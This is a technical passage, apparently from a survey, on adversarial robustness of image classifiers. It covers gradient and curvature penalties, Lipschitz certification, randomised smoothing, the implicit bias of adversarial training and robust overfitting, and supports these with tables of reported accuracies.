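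Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive a similar condition that needs no second derivatives and holds in any norm. Their loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, so it is zero at the boundary. Let s be the amount by which the correct score leads, and ω(ε) the most by which the loss can exceed its linear estimate within a distance ε. No perturbation of size ε can then change the prediction if

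s ≥ ε‖g‖\* + ω(ε).

A robust network therefore needs a large lead, a small gradient and a small linearisation error. For ordinary networks, ω(ε) has to be estimated from samples, so the condition is only a guide.

### Double backpropagation and Jacobian penalties

The first-order form of adversarial training suggests the simplest penalty, a multiple of ‖g‖\* or its square. Training needs the derivative of this penalty with respect to the weights, but g is already a derivative. Drucker and LeCun introduced the standard solution, double backpropagation, in 1991:

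1. Run the network on x and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the input to get g, keeping a record of the calculation.
3. Compute the norm of g and add it to the loss with a chosen coefficient.
4. Backpropagate the total to the weights, through both the network and the calculation in step 2.

Finlay and Oberman considered this too expensive for large networks and replaced it with a finite difference. If d is the unit vector along g, then

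‖g‖₂ ≈ (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h

for a small step h. With d held fixed, the right-hand side contains only two ordinary losses, so ordinary backpropagation is enough.

A related penalty uses the Jacobian J, which contains the input gradient of every class score. Computing its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of its squared entries, normally takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes on ImageNet. Random probes can estimate the norm with fewer passes. If v is a vector of independent random signs, one for each class, the average of ‖Jᵀv‖₂² is exactly the squared Frobenius norm. Each probe takes only one backward pass, because Jᵀv is the input gradient of the single number v·f(x). *ROAD* (2026) uses such an estimate to train image generators, and notes that each probe's gradient must be squared before averaging.

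The Frobenius norm is a crude measure of vulnerability because it counts every direction, whereas an attacker needs only the worst one. If J stretches one direction by 3 and nine others by 1, half the squared norm comes from the nine less harmful directions. Roth and colleagues penalised only the largest stretch and matched adversarial training on a ten-step attack.

*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) applies a Frobenius penalty to the Jacobian of each layer separately. Across 960 small networks, average accuracy was 76.7% with this penalty, 76.4% with an input-gradient penalty and 76.3% with neither. The tests covered clean data, mislabelled data and random noise, and Martnishn warns against extending the results to adversarial perturbations.

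### Penalising curvature

CURE, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, penalises input curvature. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of H equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z, and a finite difference gives Hz without computing H:

Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h,

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the input. Only a few eigenvalues of H are large, so most random directions would be wasted. CURE uses a single direction, sign(g) scaled to unit length, because the loss tends to curve most along the gradient. It then penalises ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖². The step h must not be too small, since the scores of a ReLU network have zero second derivatives almost everywhere and their slopes change only at the kinks between linear pieces.

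In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with CURE for 20 epochs. Its accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 rose from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 81.2% with CURE and 79.4% with adversarial training. On a wide residual network, robust accuracy was 41.4% with CURE and 45.8% with adversarial training. These results show that reducing curvature accounts for much of what adversarial training achieves. The researchers suggest that the remaining gap comes from higher-order effects or poorly tuned settings.

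### Local linearity regularisation

A small Hessian at x does not guarantee that the loss stays nearly linear throughout the budget. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the largest departure from linearity directly. For a perturbation δ, the linearisation error is

e(δ) = |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·g|.

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) takes a few gradient steps to find the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises the linearisation error e(δ), then adds λe(δ) + μ|δ·g| to the loss, where g is the gradient of the loss at the input. The search resembles an attack, but it maximises this error instead of the loss, and the two may peak at different points. A perturbation within the budget can change the loss by at most |δ·g| plus the largest linearisation error, so keeping both small throughout the budget limits the damage from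 any attack within it.

The idea came from measurements of adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the largest linearisation error was around 10 after training with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 after training with four or more. Training with short attacks therefore left the loss surface strongly curved, which can cause gradient masking. The table compares wide residual networks at a perturbation size of 8/255. The weak attack is a 20-step gradient attack, and the strongest one targets each wrong class separately.

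| Training | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the weak attack but loses eight points under the strongest, where LLR loses only three and is the most accurate. CURE did much better here than the published model, which reached 37.6% under the strongest attack. Qin and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth activation, but attribute the improvement in their retrained baselines largely to a different learning-rate schedule.

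On the first 1,000 ImageNet test images, a 152-layer residual network trained with LLR reached 47% robust accuracy at 4/255, the best reported at the time. All these results predate AutoAttack.

GradAlign uses the same principle to prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found in experiments with a simple network that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent this overfitting but is not necessary.

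### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Researchers long regarded penalties on the input gradient alone as much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed in 2024 that the penalty can work well on modern architectures. They trained a Swin-B transformer on unperturbed ImageNet photographs with the objective

0.8·L(x) + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖g‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the scale on which the network receives its pixels. This is the first-order form of ℓ∞ adversarial training with extra weight on the penalty. Dividing by 0.8 shows that the penalty has the strength the first-order form would give it at a budget of 6/255. The table gives accuracies under AutoAttack. All the networks started from ordinary pre-trained weights.

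| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| PGD-3 adversarial training at 4/255 | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty achieves over 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255, and slightly better clean accuracy than adversarial training. Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and reducing the weight on the loss to 0.6 raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

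The gap between the methods grew from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Adversarial training at a smaller budget might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255, so the true gaps there could be larger. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the gap kept widening at larger budgets but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

The gap widens because the penalty controls the gradient only at clean images. At those images, the input gradients of the two robust networks have the same average ℓ2 length, 0.31. The average size of the largest curvature is also similar, at 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training, compared with about a million in the ordinary network. Along the path towards an adversarial example, however, both gradient and curvature rise faster in the penalised network. Adversarial training evaluates the loss at perturbed inputs, so it also controls the network farther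 from the clean image.

The penalty was more stable than single-step adversarial training, which also uses the input gradient at or near the clean image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the same transformer with each method. It never collapsed with the penalty, but it suffered catastrophic overfitting when trained with FGSM and a random start. At one point, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy was 52% under FGSM but only 9.8% under 100-step PGD.

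On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer residual network trained with the penalty reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 77.7% on clean images. With PGD-3 adversarial training, it reached 42.1% and 69.8%. This comparison probably overstates the penalty's relative performance, because the adversarially trained baseline is weak. The network that Wong and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD had a clean accuracy of 82.5% and did slightly better under a similar PGD attack.

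Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried controlling the gradient's direction without penalising its size. They rewarded the network when the input gradient of a class score lined up with the edges in the image, where brightness changes sharply. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 35.0%, with 76.8% clean accuracy. Applying the same idea to the absolute value of the gradient failed, because the network learned a gradient that switched sign rapidly from pixel to pixel while its magnitude followed the edges.

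No one seems to have independently replicated the ImageNet result. Mehrpanah and colleagues used a gradient penalty as a baseline in 2026, but they used it to stabilise explanations. Martnishn's experiments did not include attacks.

### Why the penalty fails with ReLU

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated their comparison of activation functions on ResNet-50, this time using the gradient penalty instead of adversarial training, to find out why earlier gradient penalties had given disappointing results.

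| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | PGD-3: clean | PGD-3: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by more than 23 points with the gradient penalty but made little difference to adversarial training. With ReLU, the penalty severely reduced clean accuracy and added little robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps as units switch on and off, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce a penalty on it.

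A single ReLU unit, f(x) = v·max(0, wx + b), has slope vw where it is active and zero elsewhere. A penalty on the slope therefore gives a training signal for v and w but none for b, although b determines the position of the kink where the slope changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the same result for networks with more layers, in work on which features a model relies on. A penalty on the gradient of the loss can still affect the biases by changing how confident the network is, but it cannot directly move a kink away from an image. With a smooth activation, the slope depends on b, so a slope penalty gives b a training signal too.

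Finlay and Oberman, however, trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with their finite-difference penalty and reported robustness competitive with adversarial training. Their penalty may have worked because a finite difference compares the loss at two separate points, and so includes the effect of any kink between them. The ResNet-50 experiment also used only one training recipe and a penalty strong enough to compete with adversarial training, so a weaker penalty might not ruin a ReLU network. Even with smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate to stop training from collapsing.

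### When a small gradient is only masking

A small input gradient can be a sign of gradient masking. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 makes their gradients 100 times smaller, but it also shrinks the correct class's lead by the same factor, so the decision boundary does not move. Finlay and Oberman use their condition to explain why a defence that flattened a network's outputs in this way added no robustness. The gradient can also be small at an image but change sharply nearby, which their condition rules out only if ω(ε) is small too.

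Several checks can expose masking:

- **More attack steps.** For the wide network trained with CURE, going from 20 to 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks on the penalised Swin-B raised their success rate by 0.02 points.
- **Attacks without gradients.** An attack that uses only the network's outputs should not beat one that uses its gradients. On the CURE network, an attack of this type left accuracy at 44.5%, so it was weaker than PGD.
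- **Transferred attacks.** Perturbations made for another network should be less effective than those made for the network itself. Examples transferred from the adversarially trained Swin-B left the penalised one with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54% when PGD used its own gradients. Johnson and Rim found the same order for their low-rank penalty.
- **Larger budgets.** The accuracy of the penalised Swin-B fell steadily to zero as the budget grew.

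Passing these checks makes masking unlikely but does not exclude a stronger attack. Only a proof can do that.

### The Lipschitz certificate

A certificate is a radius within which no perturbation can change a given prediction. With two classes and a single score, a Lipschitz constant of K gives a radius of |f(x)|/K. With more classes, let K be the constant of the whole vector of scores in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation δ can then change the difference between two scores by at most √2·K‖δ‖₂, because raising one score and lowering the other by equal amounts is the most efficient way to close a gap. The prediction at x therefore cannot change within

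radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·K).

Calculating the certified radius takes one run of the network. The radius guarantees that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts only the test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose radius is at least ε.

The gap between class scores does not show how robust a prediction is unless the network's Lipschitz constant, K, is also known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10. An ordinary 56-layer residual network favoured the correct class by 10.2, but a perturbation of length about 0.07 removed that lead. A network with K = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a lead of only about 0.34.

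Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network is NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound, but usually a very loose one. Suppose one linear layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The error grows with depth because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most.

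### Building layers with a known constant

Most certified networks avoid this looseness by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A layer with such a matrix has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and a network has a constant of at most 1 if all its layers do. Designers can impose orthogonality through the training objective, the parameterisation of the weights, or the optimiser.

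Cisse and colleagues took the first approach in 2017, adding a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² for each weight matrix W. The penalty brings W close to orthogonal but does not guarantee exact orthogonality, so it does not fix the Lipschitz constant exactly.

The second approach trains an unrestricted matrix A and converts it into an orthogonal one before use. One conversion is the matrix exponential of A − Aᵀ. In two dimensions, A − Aᵀ is determined by a single number t, and the exponential is a rotation by the angle t. The layer preserves the length of its input whatever values A takes during training. The conversion adds computation to every training step.

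The third approach keeps W orthogonal by changing the update. The optimiser discards the part of each gradient that would break orthogonality, then moves W along the curved surface of orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this method to train networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems had no more than 32 million. They also proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image edges preserves length only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign, so LipNeXt replaces convolution by shifting some channels by one pixel and mixing them with orthogonal matrices.

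Transformers are harder to certify because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies parts of the input by one another, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A known Lipschitz constant gives no useful guarantee if the gaps between scores are tiny. With K fixed at 1, a network cannot widen these gaps by scaling up its weights, so training has to encourage larger gaps in another way. One common loss subtracts an offset, typically √2·ε, from the correct score before computing the cross-entropy, so the correct score remains the highest only if it exceeded the others by more than the offset.

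### What certified accuracy reaches

The table shows the best results from Hu and colleagues, with radii measured in the ℓ2 norm. Some of the networks trained on extra images from a generative model.

| Dataset | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
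| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |

On ImageNet, a network with two billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A second network, trained for a radius of 1, reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. The best earlier Lipschitz network reached 14.2% certified accuracy at the same radius.

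At small ℓ2 budgets, certified accuracy is now not far below accuracy measured under attack. In the SAM experiments of Zhang and colleagues, adversarially trained 18-layer networks reached 84.8% on CIFAR-10 and 57.9% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 32/255. LipNeXt has certified accuracies of 81.7% and 55.2% at a slightly larger radius, but it is a much larger network and was trained on generated images.

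The gap is much wider at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured at this ℓ∞ budget. On ImageNet, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 4/255 can have an ℓ2 length of about 6, yet the adversarially trained Swin-B classifies 56% of attacked images correctly.

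The two figures differ partly because certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, as *LiST* (2026) explains, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The certificate assumes that the scores change at the maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary. If they change more slowly, the boundary is farther away than the certified distance.

Lipschitz networks also fit the data less well. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is about 20 points below that of the adversarially trained Swin-B. The constraint does not seem to be the fundamental obstacle, because Brau and colleagues describe a proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that constant on a bounded set. Increasing model size has helped so far. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy at a radius of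 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. More data also helps, but Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added only about five points.

Randomised smoothing offers certificates without restricting the architecture. It classifies many copies of an input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and returns the most common answer. If the two leading classes receive shares p and q of the votes, the certified ℓ2 radius is

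(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This is also a Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over noise limits how quickly the transformed vote shares can change. However, estimating the shares takes thousands of runs per image and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

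Even a Lipschitz certificate depends on correct software. Many programs estimate a layer's constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes K too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in a widely used certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic and approximation of the matrix exponential introduce small departures from orthogonality during training. It corrects them after each pass through the data, but its certificates still depend on the accuracy of the whole calculation.

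## How implicit bias acts inside adversarial training

The adversarial objective measures the loss only on perturbed training inputs, and a large network can make that loss small in many ways. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that infinitely many large networks fit the perturbed training set almost perfectly and are robust on new inputs, if the classes are well separated and the perturbation budget is not too large. The proof constructs these networks but does not show that training finds them. As in ordinary training, the optimiser and the architecture influence which network training reaches.

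### The limit of gradient descent on separable data

With a linear model and a budget ε below the largest achievable margin, many directions bring the adversarial loss arbitrarily close to zero. In their 2019 paper on separable data, Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent chooses the direction that solves

minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖\* ≥ 1 for every example i.

When a linear classifier is adversarially trained, gradient descent favours the direction that minimises ‖w‖₂ while keeping every score at 1 or more under the worst perturbation. The same direction also minimises ‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖\* subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1, for some λ that depends on the perturbation budget ε and the data. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that keep this sum small, where the ℓ2 norm comes from the optimiser and ‖w‖\* comes from the attack.

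Under ℓ∞ attack, the mixture combines the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. In the earlier example with training points (3, 1) and (−3, −1), a classifier with positive weights has a score of (3 − ε)w₁ + (1 − ε)w₂ after the attack. For ε below 1, gradient descent tends to the direction (3 − ε, 1 − ε), and the second weight becomes zero when ε is 1.

| Training budget ε | Limit of gradient descent | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary |
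|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | (5, 1) | 2.67 |
| 0.9 | (21, 1) | 2.91 |
| from 1 to just under 3 | (1, 0) | 3 |

Ordinary training already keeps both points 2.5 from the boundary, so a perturbation budget of 0.5 does not rule out its solution. Adversarial training adds robustness because the perturbations change the gradient, and therefore the implicit bias.

Under ℓ2 attack, the two norms are the same, so adversarial training converges to the same direction as ordinary training but can approach it much faster. Suppose the largest margin is 1. Reducing the adversarial loss to e⁻¹⁰ along the best direction requires a weight vector w of length 10/(1 − ε), which is 10 for ε = 0 and 100 for ε = 0.9. The part of w that points away from the best direction stays bounded, so w gets closer to that direction as it grows. Li and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√T over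 T steps if ε is just below the largest margin, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. Setting ε this way requires knowing the margin in advance.

### Large learning rates

For attacks in norms other than ℓ2, the 2019 proof holds only for learning rates exponentially small in √d, where d is the number of features. The proof requires the loss to fall at every step, so the learning rate must be small compared with one over the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. The curvature of the exponential loss grows with the loss, so the highest loss during training limits the learning rate.

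That peak can come after the first step. Training starts from zero weights, where a perturbation has no effect, so the first step follows the clean gradient. This step may produce a weight vector w of length 1 spread evenly over all d features, with an ℓ1 norm of √d. An ℓ∞ attack can then multiply the loss by exp(ε√d), and the proof requires a learning rate smaller by the same factor. With d = 3,072, inputs of length 1 and ε = 0.5, this factor alone reduces the learning rate to about 10⁻¹².

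The exponential factor matters much less for typical photographs. Scaling a CIFAR-10 image to length 1 shrinks a budget of 8/255 to about 0.001, which makes exp(ε√d) about 1.06. Other factors in the bound still grow with d.

Feng and Paudice later proved that gradient descent has the same limit under ℓ∞ attack for any constant learning rate. Their proof, which allows the loss to rise, splits w into a part along the limiting direction, which grows at least as fast as ln t, and a remainder that grows no faster than ln ln t. The gap between the direction of w and its limit therefore shrinks at least as fast as ln ln t / ln t, and they give a dataset on which it shrinks no faster. This ratio is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

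Although the limit is the same, adversarial training may be much less smooth. In ordinary logistic regression, the loss eventually falls at every step even with a large learning rate, and a well-chosen large rate reduces the final loss from about 1/T to about 1/T². Feng and Paudice show that neither property is guaranteed in adversarial training. Their counterexample has one training point with one large feature and a huge number of features smaller than ε. A step on the clean gradient gives the small features positive weights. The attack then reverses those features, so the next step pushes their weights below zero. The weights keep oscillating, and their ℓ1 norm keeps the adversarial loss high.

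For any sufficiently large number of steps T, some such dataset keeps the loss above a fixed constant after T steps, whatever the learning rate. But that dataset needs 16T⁴ + 1 features, or about 286 million for T = 65. On any fixed dataset that a linear classifier can fit robustly, the loss after t steps falls roughly as 1/t.

### Which norm suits an ℓ∞ attack

These limits describe the training points. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, ask which weight norm training should keep small to make a linear classifier robust on new inputs. They assume that some true rule w\* labels every input correctly, even under attack. For m training examples and an ℓ∞ attacker, their upper bounds on robust error, leaving out a term for sampling luck, are

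- small ℓ1 norm: ‖w\*‖₁ · (max‖x‖∞ · √(2 ln 2d) + ε) / (2√m);
- small ℓ2 norm: ‖w\*‖₂ · (max‖x‖₂ + ε√d) / (2√m).

The second bound contains ε√d because weights with an ℓ2 norm of 1 can have an ℓ1 norm as large as √d, and the effect of an ℓ∞ attack grows with the ℓ1 norm. The table gives both bounds for d = 512, without the factor 1/(2√m). Non-zero entries have size 1, and there are four in sparse vectors and 512 in dense ones.

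| True rule | Inputs | Small ℓ1 norm | Small ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparse | dense | 15 + 4ε | 45 + 45ε |
| sparse | sparse | 15 + 4ε | 4 + 45ε |
| dense | dense | 1,906 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε |
| dense | sparse | 1,906 + 512ε | 45 + 512ε |

When the true rule is sparse, an ℓ∞ attack adds 11 times as much to the error bound with a small ℓ2 norm, which gradient descent tends to produce, as with a small ℓ1 norm. When the rule is dense, the attack adds the same amount with either norm, and the overall bound is smaller for ℓ2. An ℓ1 penalty is therefore not always the best defence against ℓ∞ attacks, as duality alone would suggest. The bounds are very loose, so only the comparison between them is informative.

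### Changing the optimiser or the parameterisation

Tsilivis and colleagues extend the result of Li and colleagues to steepest descent in other norms, in the limit of infinitely small steps. Training on the adversarial loss then tends to the classifier that keeps every perturbed score at 1 or more and has the smallest norm, measured in the same norm as the steepest descent. Coordinate descent is steepest descent in the ℓ1 norm, so it gives the classifier with the smallest ℓ1 norm. In the two-point example, it reaches (1, 0) at every budget below 3, while gradient descent reaches it only when the budget is at least 1.

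The choice of optimiser matters most at intermediate values of ε. It stops mattering as ε approaches the largest achievable margin, because every optimiser then approaches the maximally robust classifier.

Changing how a model's weights are parameterised can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. A diagonal linear network replaces each weight wⱼ with aⱼ² − bⱼ² and trains aⱼ and bⱼ. It can represent the same classifiers, but gradient descent now favours a small sum of aⱼ² + bⱼ² over all features. The smallest value of aⱼ² + bⱼ² that gives the weight wⱼ is |wⱼ|, so minimising the sum is the same as minimising ‖w‖₁. The theorem guarantees only a KKT point of this problem, but Tsilivis and colleagues expect that it is also the best solution.

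They compared the three methods on synthetic data with 512 features and between 64 and 1,024 training examples. With a sparse rule and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy than gradient descent even in ordinary training, and adversarial training increased this advantage. With a dense rule and dense inputs, all three were similar in ordinary training, but in adversarial training with few examples, the robust gap was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. The bounds had not predicted this, so sparsity is only part of the explanation.

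### What happens in neural networks

Tsilivis and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Lyu and Zhu about homogeneous networks. Under some conditions on the attack, adversarial training by gradient flow converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimising ½‖θ‖² while keeping every perturbed training score at 1 or more. The preference for small weights that produces fragile ReLU networks therefore remains, but the constraint excludes the most fragile ones. On the 3,332 orthogonal inputs discussed earlier, any ℓ2 budget above 1.7 rules out the network with one neuron per class. Above that budget, implicit bias still influences which of the remaining networks training reaches.

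To see whether the optimiser matters in practice, Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s, using 250 training images. Gradient descent and sign descent gave similar accuracy in ordinary training. In adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but sign descent scored 4.11 points higher on test images, averaged over three runs.

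With convolutional networks and all ten digits, gradient descent was the better of the two. Its advantage grew as the budget increased and the training set shrank.

These results support the claim that implicit bias matters more under adversarial training, but they do not show which optimiser to use. In linear models, sign descent is the optimiser suited to ℓ1 attacks, so its success against ℓ∞ attacks in the ReLU network would not be expected from the linear theory. The experiments also used only small networks and subsets of MNIST.

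### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely reduces test accuracy. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on test images peaks, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed this in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and called it robust overfitting. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and also affects networks trained with strong, multi-step attacks. The table shows robust accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ PGD attacks.

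| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. For an 18-layer residual network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the 53.3% they would have got by using the test set to choose the checkpoint.

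Early stopping also explains much of the apparent advantage of TRADES. Its published robust accuracy of 56.6% came from a network saved soon after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Standard PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same kind of attack.

They then tried other common remedies for overfitting on the 18-layer network, tuning each one. Cutout hides a random patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. For the last row, they added 500,000 unlabelled images and used an ordinary classifier to guess the labels.

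| Method | End of training | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| Extra images | 52.9% | 59.8% |

When training ran to the end, none of these methods beat early stopping alone. Combining the penalties, cutout or mixup with early stopping added at most about half a percentage point. Only the extra images gave a clear improvement, and they still needed early stopping because robust accuracy varied widely between epochs.

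Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline in robust accuracy, and their peaks were lower. Larger networks also overfitted, but they reached a higher peak. This is evidence against the idea that the networks are simply too large, and it is consistent with the proof by Shi and colleagues that a network can fit the perturbed training set and still be robust on new inputs.

Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting may come from an implicit bias that takes effect late in training. In their 2-versus-7 experiment, gradient descent led to robust overfitting and sign descent did not, although both fitted the perturbed training set perfectly. This result is consistent with their suggestion, but one small experiment cannot establish the cause.

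Extra data remains the most effective remedy. According to Tsilivis and colleagues, progress in adversarial training had largely stalled by 2024, and the remaining gains came mainly from extreme amounts of synthetic data.

### Flatness of the adversarial loss

Robust overfitting also changes the loss surface around the trained weights. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* measures flatness as the average rise in adversarial loss on test images after random changes to the weights. Each layer's change can be up to half as long as that layer's weight vector, and the images are attacked again after each change. Because the changes are relative to each layer's size, simple rescaling does not affect the result. Rescaling can change sharpness, however, and in one network it changed sharpness from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

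The table shows some results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255. Test accuracy is measured against AutoAttack on 1,000 images, and a lower loss rise means a flatter minimum.

| Training | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy, end of training | Robust test accuracy, early stopping | Average loss rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 89.3% | 37.2% | 45.4% | 1.21 |
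| Stronger weight decay | 67.2% | 41.9% | 45.2% | 0.50 |
| TRADES | 84.2% | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.57 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 56.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 0.35 |
| AutoAugment (learned image transformations) | 52.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 0.49 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 56.8% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 0.32 |

The methods with higher robust accuracy at the end of training also had flatter minima. In the baseline network, the loss surface became sharper as robust overfitting progressed, so early stopping selected a flatter point. Across all the networks tested, the correlation between sharpness and adversarial test loss was 0.85 when sharpness was measured using the average weight change, but only 0.54 using the worst one.

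The correlation does not show that flatness causes robustness. Both quantities depend on the network's confidence, and a less confident network can have a lower loss without classifying more images correctly. Label smoothing, which trains the network to make less confident predictions, reduced the loss rise from 1.21 to 0.65 but improved robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. Replacing ReLU with SiLU made the minimum sharper, at 1.71, yet raised robust accuracy by 2.8 points.

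Adversarial training may itself favour flatter minima under some conditions. Feng and Paudice trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, a constant learning rate η and squared error. In ordinary training, sharpness usually reached the edge of stability, 2/η. In adversarial training, it rose at first, then oscillated and gradually fell well below that level. Random perturbations did not have this effect. In robust overfitting, however, the minimum becomes sharper, typically after a cut in the learning rate. A lower rate raises the stability limit on sharpness, which might explain the difference, but Feng and Paudice did not test this.

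### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, explicitly aims to flatten the adversarial loss. Each training step perturbs the images to raise the loss, then perturbs the weights to raise it further. It computes the weight gradient with both perturbations in place and uses it to update the original weights. Zhang and colleagues, who studied SAM as an alternative to adversarial training, describe adversarial weight perturbation as a combination of the two.

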